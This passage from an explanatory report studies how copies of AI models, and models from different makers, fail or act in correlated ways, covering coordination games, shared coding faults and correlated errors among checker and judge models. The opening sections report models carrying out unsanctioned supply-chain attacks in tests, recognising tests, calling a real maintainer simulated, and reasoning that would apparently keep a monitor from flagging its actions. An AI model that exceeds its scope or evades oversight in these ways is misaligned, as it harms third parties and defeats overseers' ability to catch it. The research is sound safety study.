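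A shared instruction can change θ for every copy at once. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on the ten scenarios in which it had misbehaved most often in early testing. It attacked in 26 of 50 runs. With one added line defining anything not listed as in scope as out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. In a fleet of 1,000 agents facing these scenarios, that line would prevent more than 400 attacks, and a company that deleted such a line from a shared prompt could cause hundreds.

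A low rate in these tests can also depend on circumstances that might change for every copy at once. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason it wrote down was a practical barrier. Mythos 5, which attacked far more often, also mostly gave practical reasons when it stopped, such as being unable to create an email account. If such a barrier disappeared, θ could rise for all copies of these models together.

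The test itself is another such circumstance. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, every copy will tend to pass, and testing more copies won't reveal how they behave elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked more often than it would in a real setting, because in 89% of runs it concluded that its tools' outputs were fabricated.

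Copies of a model with different roles don't always fail together. As the researchers added clarifications to the summary, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet copies with the same summary kept attacking. The question and the task are different situations, with different values of θ, so a copy asked to review an action might object to something that another copy would do.

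But this protection is limited. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would probably not have raised an alarm, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

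## Can copies of one model act differently when they need to?

In some tasks, agents do well only if they spread out. Drivers shouldn't all take the same road, and jobs shouldn't all go to the same server. Copies of a model that get the same input have the same policy, but they can still spread out if that policy randomizes. If x_a is the probability of choosing option a, two independent draws from the shared policy agree with probability

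$$\sum_a x_a^2$$

The chance that two copies choose the same option is 100% if their policy always picks one option. It is lowest, at 1/n, if the policy picks all n options equally often. For example, two copies that each name a random letter of the alphabet agree 3.8% of the time.

Smooth regret matchers that gain by differing end up choosing uniformly at random among any number of options, as in the earlier example with two letters. Suppose members of one large population meet in pairs, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. Option a then yields 1 − x_a on average, so in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) x_a is proportional to exp(−λx_a), and x_a exp(λx_a) is the same for every option. Since that expression always rises with x_a, all the probabilities must be equal. The population's shared policy would therefore spread its members out as well as any shared policy can,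 which language models usually fail to do.

### Naming the same city or a different one

Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a month. In the picking condition, subjects could give any valid answer. The coordination condition rewarded them for matching a partner's answer, and the divergence condition rewarded them for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times per condition, in separate calls. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

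| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The copies responded to both rewards. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Their trouble differing would hurt firms in the earlier hiring example, where firms do better if their agents read different documents.

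The reward for differing explains only part of the fall from 58% to 27%, because the picking prompt was the only one that didn't tell the models to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction lowered agreement in the picking condition from 57% to 45% for the 14 models still available. The same models agreed 26% of the time in the divergence condition.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, about as often as when they were supposed to match. Copies of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B agreed only 11% or 12% of the time when they were supposed to differ, which is still more often than people did.

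The models' written reasoning suggests why they did badly. In the divergence condition, they most often reasoned that they should choose something obscure. This works if the partner gives a popular answer. But if two copies both reject Paris as too obvious and follow the same steps to find a less obvious city, they may well name the same one.

The models could produce alternative answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time. When one copy followed this procedure and the other had the ordinary instructions to diverge, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as people. Part of that improvement came from giving the copies different instructions, which made their policies different.

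Other changes helped less. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum reduced agreement in all three conditions, which improved divergence but worsened coordination, and people were still better at differing. Giving the models 50 personas based on the age, occupation and other traits of the human subjects brought the copies closer to human behavior, but they still differed less reliably than people. For pairs of different models, personas worsened coordination without improving divergence.

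Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had almost no effect on agreement, which fell by 2.0 percentage points in the divergence condition and rose by 1.7 points in the coordination condition. The models discussed randomizing more often in their reasoning, but this rarely led to different choices.

### Too many agents at the bar

Agents that play repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds, which might help them choose different actions. The classic test is the El Farol bar problem, in which everyone wants to go to a bar if it isn't too crowded, and everyone has to decide at the same time.

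In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents play this game for 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent saw the attendance for the last five to ten rounds. An agent won a round if it went and the bar had room for everyone who came, or if it stayed home and the bar was overcrowded.

For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen if each agent went at random with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Average attendance then equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each agent goes with probability 1/3, and the bar is overloaded if two or three of them go:

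$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{6}{27} + \tfrac{1}{27} = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 25.9\%$$

The second setting has four agents and a bar with two places. If each agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go, the probability that at least three go and overload the bar is 5/16, or 31.25%. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%.

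These benchmarks describe what a system's designer might want, which isn't what agents would learn from the game's payoffs. With four agents, one that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and one that stays at home wins if all three go. If everyone goes with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

This gives p ≈ 0.65, which overloads the bar about 57% of the time. In a QRE, p is between 0.5 and 0.65, depending on λ, so the overload rate is between 31% and 57%. The smaller models were within this range, so they did no worse than agents with a shared equilibrium policy could. The larger models did worse than agents in any QRE would.

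Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to shared reasoning. They point out that a shared random policy would be fairly safe, but agents that draw the same conclusion from the same attendance record all go on the same night. This is plausible, but overload rates can't confirm it, because agents can also overload the bar by going too often. Four agents that each independently went 74% of the time would produce the larger models' 72.5% overload rate.

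Some results fit this simpler explanation. In groups of three, with room for one at the bar, agents that the prompt described as optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, although their actions were almost uncorrelated. Agents described as cautious overloaded it in only 25%.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence because the runs also differed in these descriptions, which matter a lot, and in how the software added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge these differences, and they report no confidence intervals. The groups also seem to have combined models from three companies, so this may not be a test of identical copies.

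In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that reinforcement learning and a mixture of models both increased overload when places were scarce, but that overload was close to zero when places were plentiful.

### When a better model stops winning

The minority game is a simpler version of the same problem. An odd number of agents simultaneously choose one of two sides, and those on the side with fewer agents win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the game to study how much a stronger model is worth when competitors have it too. In the paper's pilot, 11 agents played for 1 point per win and −1 per loss. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, along with its own recent choices and score.

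Suppose that after some history the weaker agents lean towards one side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Each stronger agent detects this and chooses the opposite side with probability q. On average, a weaker agent then adds 2ε to the lead of the crowd's side, and a stronger agent reduces it by 2q − 1. If f is the share of stronger agents, the two effects balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives the threshold

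$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}$$

For example, with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Below this share, the weaker agents' lean determines which side has the majority, and the stronger agents usually win by choosing the other side.

Above the threshold, the result depends on whether the stronger agents take one another into account. If they herd, they all keep opposing the crowd, become the majority and lose. In a very large population, their advantage (their average payoff minus that of the weaker agents) then switches from +0.8 to −0.8. If they share the winning side, just enough of them leave it to keep it in the minority, and they keep an advantage of 2ε/f, which would be +0.4 at a share of 50%.

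Chong and colleagues estimated ε = 0.039 from games with only weaker agents and q = 0.737 from games with one stronger agent. These values give a threshold of 14%, which falls between one and two agents out of 11. The table compares the measured advantage with both predictions for a group of 11.

| Stronger agents | Measured | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
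| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are close to the herding prediction throughout. In these mixed groups, the correlation between two stronger agents' choices was between 0.22 and 0.25, while for weaker agents it was close to zero. This fits the previous section's account of correlated failures, with the history of play as the shared situation. The choices of agents that respond to that history with reliability q should have a correlation of (2q − 1)², which is 0.22 here.

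In this game, too, a QRE is a shared policy of choosing each side half the time. Eleven agents that each choose by coin toss lose about 0.25 per round on average, because the larger side always loses. Groups of only the weaker model lost about the same amount, 0.26, but groups of only the stronger model lost 0.40.

The pilot is too small to establish much more than the direction of the effect. Each result comes from one to three runs, with only 50 rounds of each counted. The lone stronger agent's advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance, and that agent still lost 0.13 per round. The two runs with six stronger agents gave −0.25 and −0.41.

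The reversal also doesn't prove that the stronger model detects which way the crowd leans, because six agents out of 11 are the majority whenever they agree, whatever their reason. Chong and colleagues calculated that a shared rule unrelated to the crowd would produce −0.28.

### The effect of seeing the same history

The clearest evidence that a shared history makes agents move together comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), which showed the history to some groups and hid it from others. In the experiment, 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, each had one job to submit to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two.

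Some groups saw how many requests each server had received and completed in the previous round. In all 12 of these groups, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. In groups that couldn't see the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and these groups finished their jobs sooner.

Shared history can also help. In another version, server A failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74% of their deadlines without the request counts and 20% with them, because the others could see from one agent's success that A was working again.

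But when every agent knows that A works, too many may choose it. Ezaki and colleagues set up a final round with nine jobs left and told all nine agents that A had just completed a request. The servers could complete eight of the nine jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If the agents choose independently, the best shared policy is to choose A 74% of the time, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. In the Nash equilibrium where all nine share a policy, they choose A 81% of the time and complete 7.29 jobs on average. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is close to the best policy if λ is about 7 and each completed job has a payoff of 1.

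None of the five models came close to this. Nearly all the agents running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. The agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many requests to the smaller one, and completed 4.88 jobs.

The agents didn't know that nine of them were left. Telling them this made no difference to Haiku or, on average, to Luna. But crowding onto A did no harm when only six jobs remained or when rejected jobs got a second round.

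### Private randomness as a remedy

A simple remedy is to give every agent its own random number. Ezaki and colleagues tested this in the same final round, without telling the agents what the number was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw nine different ones. Across all the groups, each prompt appeared equally often in the two conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

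| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For Sol and Gemini, different numbers brought the result close to the best that independent agents can achieve. The overall share of requests to A barely changed. Sol sent 160 of 216 requests there when groups shared a number and 158 when they didn't. The different numbers mainly changed how the agents that chose B were distributed among the groups.

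Sol apparently treats the number as an instruction. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. A rule like this leads agents to make different choices only if their numbers differ.

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found the same weakness in groups of four. Each agent decided whether to participate, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the share that participated and a target of one third. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice, still participating with probability 1/3, it is 0.22.

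Each prompt also included an identifier, a long string of letters and digits. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Losses were no higher than for independent draws when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four agents in a group shared one, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, and losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19.

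Giving agents different identifiers didn't always make them act differently. Many real systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so identifiers created together start with the same digits. With these, nearly all the agents participated, because every identifier was in the lowest third. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped only somewhat. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

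In the minority game, private random numbers reduced the correlation between stronger agents from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them, and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six. With three, the correlation hardly changed. The random numbers didn't restore the stronger model's advantage, which was still −0.24 with six agents, although that figure comes from a single run. According to the logs, the agents made little use of the random numbers. They could have used them to toss a fair coin by choosing side A whenever the number was below one half, but the stronger agents' choices matched that rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

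Even agents that can toss a perfect coin need to know how often to do so. Chong and colleagues showed that stronger agents keep their advantage above the threshold only if they replace more than a certain fraction of their choices with coin flips:

$$r^* = 1 - \frac{2\epsilon(1-f)}{(2q-1)f}$$

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this fraction is 22% when the stronger agents make up 30% of the population, 67% when they make up half, and 96% when they make up 90%, at which point they ignore almost all the information about the crowd that the better model could provide.

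Choosing the right probability and acting with that probability are separate skills. In the letter-choosing task described earlier, Foster found that no model reliably matched a stated probability on its own, but they came close when given a tool that supplied random numbers. Most were still exploitable in matching pennies, where they had to work out the probability themselves. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models randomized more when the prompt told them that uniform random play was the equilibrium, while weaker ones stayed predictable.

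Having the developer set the probability may be safer. In the server task, Ezaki and colleagues told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above the expected 7.40 because of luck in the draws. A rule that assigned B to agents with numbers below 0.22 but left the others free to choose helped Haiku and harmed Luna. More than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also chose B, and completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25.

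### Roles, positions and memories

Random draws sometimes send too many agents to one place, so even the best independent policy wastes some capacity. Agents can avoid this if something distinguishes them and they all know how to use it. For example, two copies never collide if each knows its player number and Player 1 takes the first option while Player 2 takes the second.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) may have observed something like this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then scored pairs of copies on a scale from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (the Nash equilibrium) to 1 (the best outcome). In games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

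Two copies with identical inputs can't do that well on average, because independent draws from one policy over n options match at least 1/n of the time. So something must have distinguished the two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and the most likely explanation is that the copies used these roles to choose differently.

Copies can also become different through their experiences. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents at random points on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents could talk to their neighbours and move one step at a time, and each wrote its own memory.

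The agents didn't all act alike. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that chose to stay put at each step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. Agents that had been inside longer were more likely to stay. In one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others, and some agents never went in.

In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. The prompt gave the agents no goal, so this doesn't show how well they could have avoided crowding if they had tried. They also had an advantage over the agents in the other experiments because they could see that the bar was full and leave, whereas agents that choose at the same moment find out only afterwards.

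## Does mixing models from different makers help?

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices and fail in the same ways, so developers often combine models from several companies. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming experiment, two different models were much better than two copies of one model at giving different answers. It's less clear that different models also fail at different times. Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them on much of the same public text, and some tasks are hard for every model.

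### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. According to Ron and colleagues, the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

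In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, three programming languages and 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 programs the agents were asked to write, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test. In a run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

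Only 21 of the programs ever failed. In 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems, so changing the system made only a modest difference.

Most of the shared failures came from the program's check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the radii are 4.25 and 2. A smaller group of faults arose because the specification left open how to measure an angle. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers in borderline cases because of the tolerance the program used to compare numbers.

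Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote on each input. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

These figures make voting look more effective against shared faults than it was. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387. The other two programs in its group nearly always outvoted it. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so their vote couldn't be wrong.

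Nearly all the remaining failures seem to come from about 419 inputs on which the same 18 or so programs failed. If a share θ of programs fails on an input, a vote among three random programs fails with probability

$$3\theta^2(1-\theta)+\theta^3$$

With 18 faulty programs out of 48, θ is 38% and the vote fails 32% of the time, which matches the share of groups that failed at least once. Voting therefore removed almost all the harm from one unusually bad program but only slightly reduced the risk from the common fault.

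A developer could also have avoided the fault by choosing a better programmer. None of the accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex ever failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. They calculated how much a vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that improvement the vote delivered. A vote among five programs from a mixture of models delivered 44% of the improvement, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompting strategy had hardly any.

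Even so, the best pairing of models solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 98% alone. The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake, so programs that fail different tests may still share a fault.

### Different models or different makers?

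Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in a much larger set of models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job.

When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so unlike failure correlation, it doesn't reflect how often they fail together. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing implies.

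Having the same maker raised agreement between two models by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, raised it by 8 points. Agreement was also about 14 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the résumé ratings, sharing a maker had no significant effect, but more accurate models again had more similar errors.

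Three papers allow a more direct comparison because they measured correlations between models' failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general and harder exam questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

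| Task | Same maker or model family | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder exam questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers, strongest models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Accepting false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Changing the maker reduced the correlation by at most 0.10. Similarly, in Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, the capability of a pair of models predicted correlated behavior, but a shared maker did not.

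Replacing copies of one model with different models seems to matter more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. By the 1/ρ rule from an earlier section, even an unlimited number of answers would be worth about 1.1 independent ones in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Errors from models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from other models.

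Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated hiring. More applicants were rejected by every firm when the firms used different models from one company than when they used models chosen at random. But this difference was small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model.

### When every model fails

Neither a vote among models nor a router (software that chooses a model for each question) can produce a correct answer that none of the models gave. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote or router can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions.

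Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 makers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so the models had something in common that the pairwise correlations didn't capture. But with only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also have wrong reference answers, which would count against every model.

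In practice, a router may not get close to the limit. On Chen's general questions, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router choosing among all 15 would have been right 96.7% of the time. The four routers Chen tested closed at most 9% of that gap, and two of them did worse than always using the best model. The questions contained little information about which model would be right when the strongest ones disagreed.

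### Do forecasting models make the same errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much higher correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three makers. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle.

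The number doesn't support that conclusion, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters answering the same question share its outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose two people each choose a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

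$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=0.75$$

Two people guessing independently would have nearly the same error correlation as the three models. Real people's errors on the same questions would also be measured against the same outcomes, but Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick instead of measuring it on the Metaculus questions. The claim that the models' correlation is three to five times the human one therefore has no sound basis.

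A fairer test would look separately at questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The outcome is constant within each set, so it can't create a correlation. The average forecasts are better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Spiro also tested whether people had started to follow the models. After ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasts didn't move measurably closer to the models' forecasts, beyond what would be expected from both becoming more accurate. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

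### Why a similar checker misses the same errors

Companies often use one model to check another's work. This helps only if the checker notices the errors that the first model tends to make. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this case. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error in a given situation, and m the chance that the checker would miss it. If the two act independently within each situation, the chance that an error gets through is

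$$E[b\,m]=E[b]\,E[m]+\text{Cov}(b,m)$$

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the builder tends to make them. Suppose the builder makes an error on half of the hardest 10% of tasks and on no others, and the checker would miss 80% of errors on those hard tasks and 10% on the rest. Averaged over all tasks, the builder's error rate is 5% and the checker's miss rate is 17%, so a company that assumed independence would expect 0.85% of tasks to end in an undetected error. The actual figure is 4%, because all the builder's errors occur on the hard tasks, where the checker misses 80% of them.

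Ghanem proposes that a company detect this by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently of the builder. In this example the rates are 80% and 17%. A checker from another company might do better, but it may have learned from the same public code. Ordinary test software and mathematical proofs can be more independent for the kinds of fault they cover.

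Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. For example, a grader might be right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. In the real data, graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same maker. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

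Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a checker from another model family helps. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers that share to 6.3%. A more accurate second checker can therefore prevent more shared errors than a less similar one.

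The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. With one method of reading the models' internal verdicts, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, mixing families increased the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. However, these models judged fixed claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

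Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### What more training can fix

Cohen and colleagues separate mistakes caused by the training sample from those caused by random choices during training, and they proved how much it takes to overcome each kind.

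In the earlier example, a shared sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants. The developers need about 4,600 records to reduce this chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. The general theorem shows that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that every model fails.

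For mistakes that depend on random choices, let q be the chance that one training run gets a particular case wrong. Let r be the chance that training on two different samples, with the same random choices, gives different answers for that case. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √r of samples, the chance that k runs all fail is at most

$$(2q+\sqrt r)^k$$

With q = 10% and r = 0.01%, for at least 99% of samples, all five runs fail together at most 0.04% of the time. The theorem gives no bound for the remaining samples, which may themselves be misleading.

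Learners with such a small r need a lot of data. If a developer can collect a separate sample for each of the five runs, the chance that all five fail is q⁵, or 0.001%, for any r. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless the developer needs a small r for some other reason.

Models from different makers probably fall between these cases. Each maker trains with its own random choices and some of its own data, but mixing their models would not remove errors caused by gaps in the public text they all use. The theorems are about learners that sort inputs into two classes, so we can't use them to work out how much of a language model's error comes from each source.

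### Are stronger models converging?

The evidence so far supports a modest case for mixing models, because models from different makers usually fail together less often than copies of one model do. A more pessimistic view is that this benefit will disappear as models improve, since they will all make the same few remaining mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and newer results suggest the same.

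Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each agreed with the reference labels on 91% to 93% of pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open models. Pairs of the strong judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

But wrong labels could account for much of this. If a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it, and each disagreement will count as an error. Suppose that 4% of labels are wrong, that strong judges really err 4% of the time and weak ones 34%, and that these real errors are independent. The table compares the correlations this would produce with the measured ones.

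| Pair of judges | Expected from wrong labels alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Two weak | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The 4% is an assumption, so this doesn't show that the strong judges' errors are independent. It does show that a few wrong labels can make good models look much more alike than poor ones. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but they ran that test on their main group of weaker judges, where the effect should be small.

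On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of answer pairs, the three strong judges agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The judges evidently share a standard that differs from the labellers', which is a shared error only if the labellers' standard is better.

Wrong reference answers don't fully explain the models' shared errors. An audit of the Fermi questions found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those questions changed the shared errors only slightly.

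Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models' failures were less similar. Wrong labels should be rare in this test because its test cases were checked against human-written solutions. On a scale where 0 means independence, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 as a pair, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. The weak models often made the same simple mistakes that the strongest models avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Failures therefore don't always become more similar as models improve, although the strongest models in this test were much weaker than those Hossain and colleagues used.

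A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures. Two of the strong judges, each wrong 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of pairs. Two of the weaker judges, each wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16%. The strong judges make fewer errors both individually and together. But adding a second strong judge to a strong one removes a smaller share of the first judge's errors than adding a second weaker judge to a weaker one.

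The most recent models named in these experiments are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Comparable measurements don't seem to exist yet for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it's unknown whether their errors are more alike.

### Choosing models that fail differently

A developer can choose models by how differently they behave instead of by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried this with 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how much structure the responses shared. Two similar texts take up less space when compressed together, because the compressor can reuse patterns from one in the other. They then corrected for the length of the responses and the characters used.

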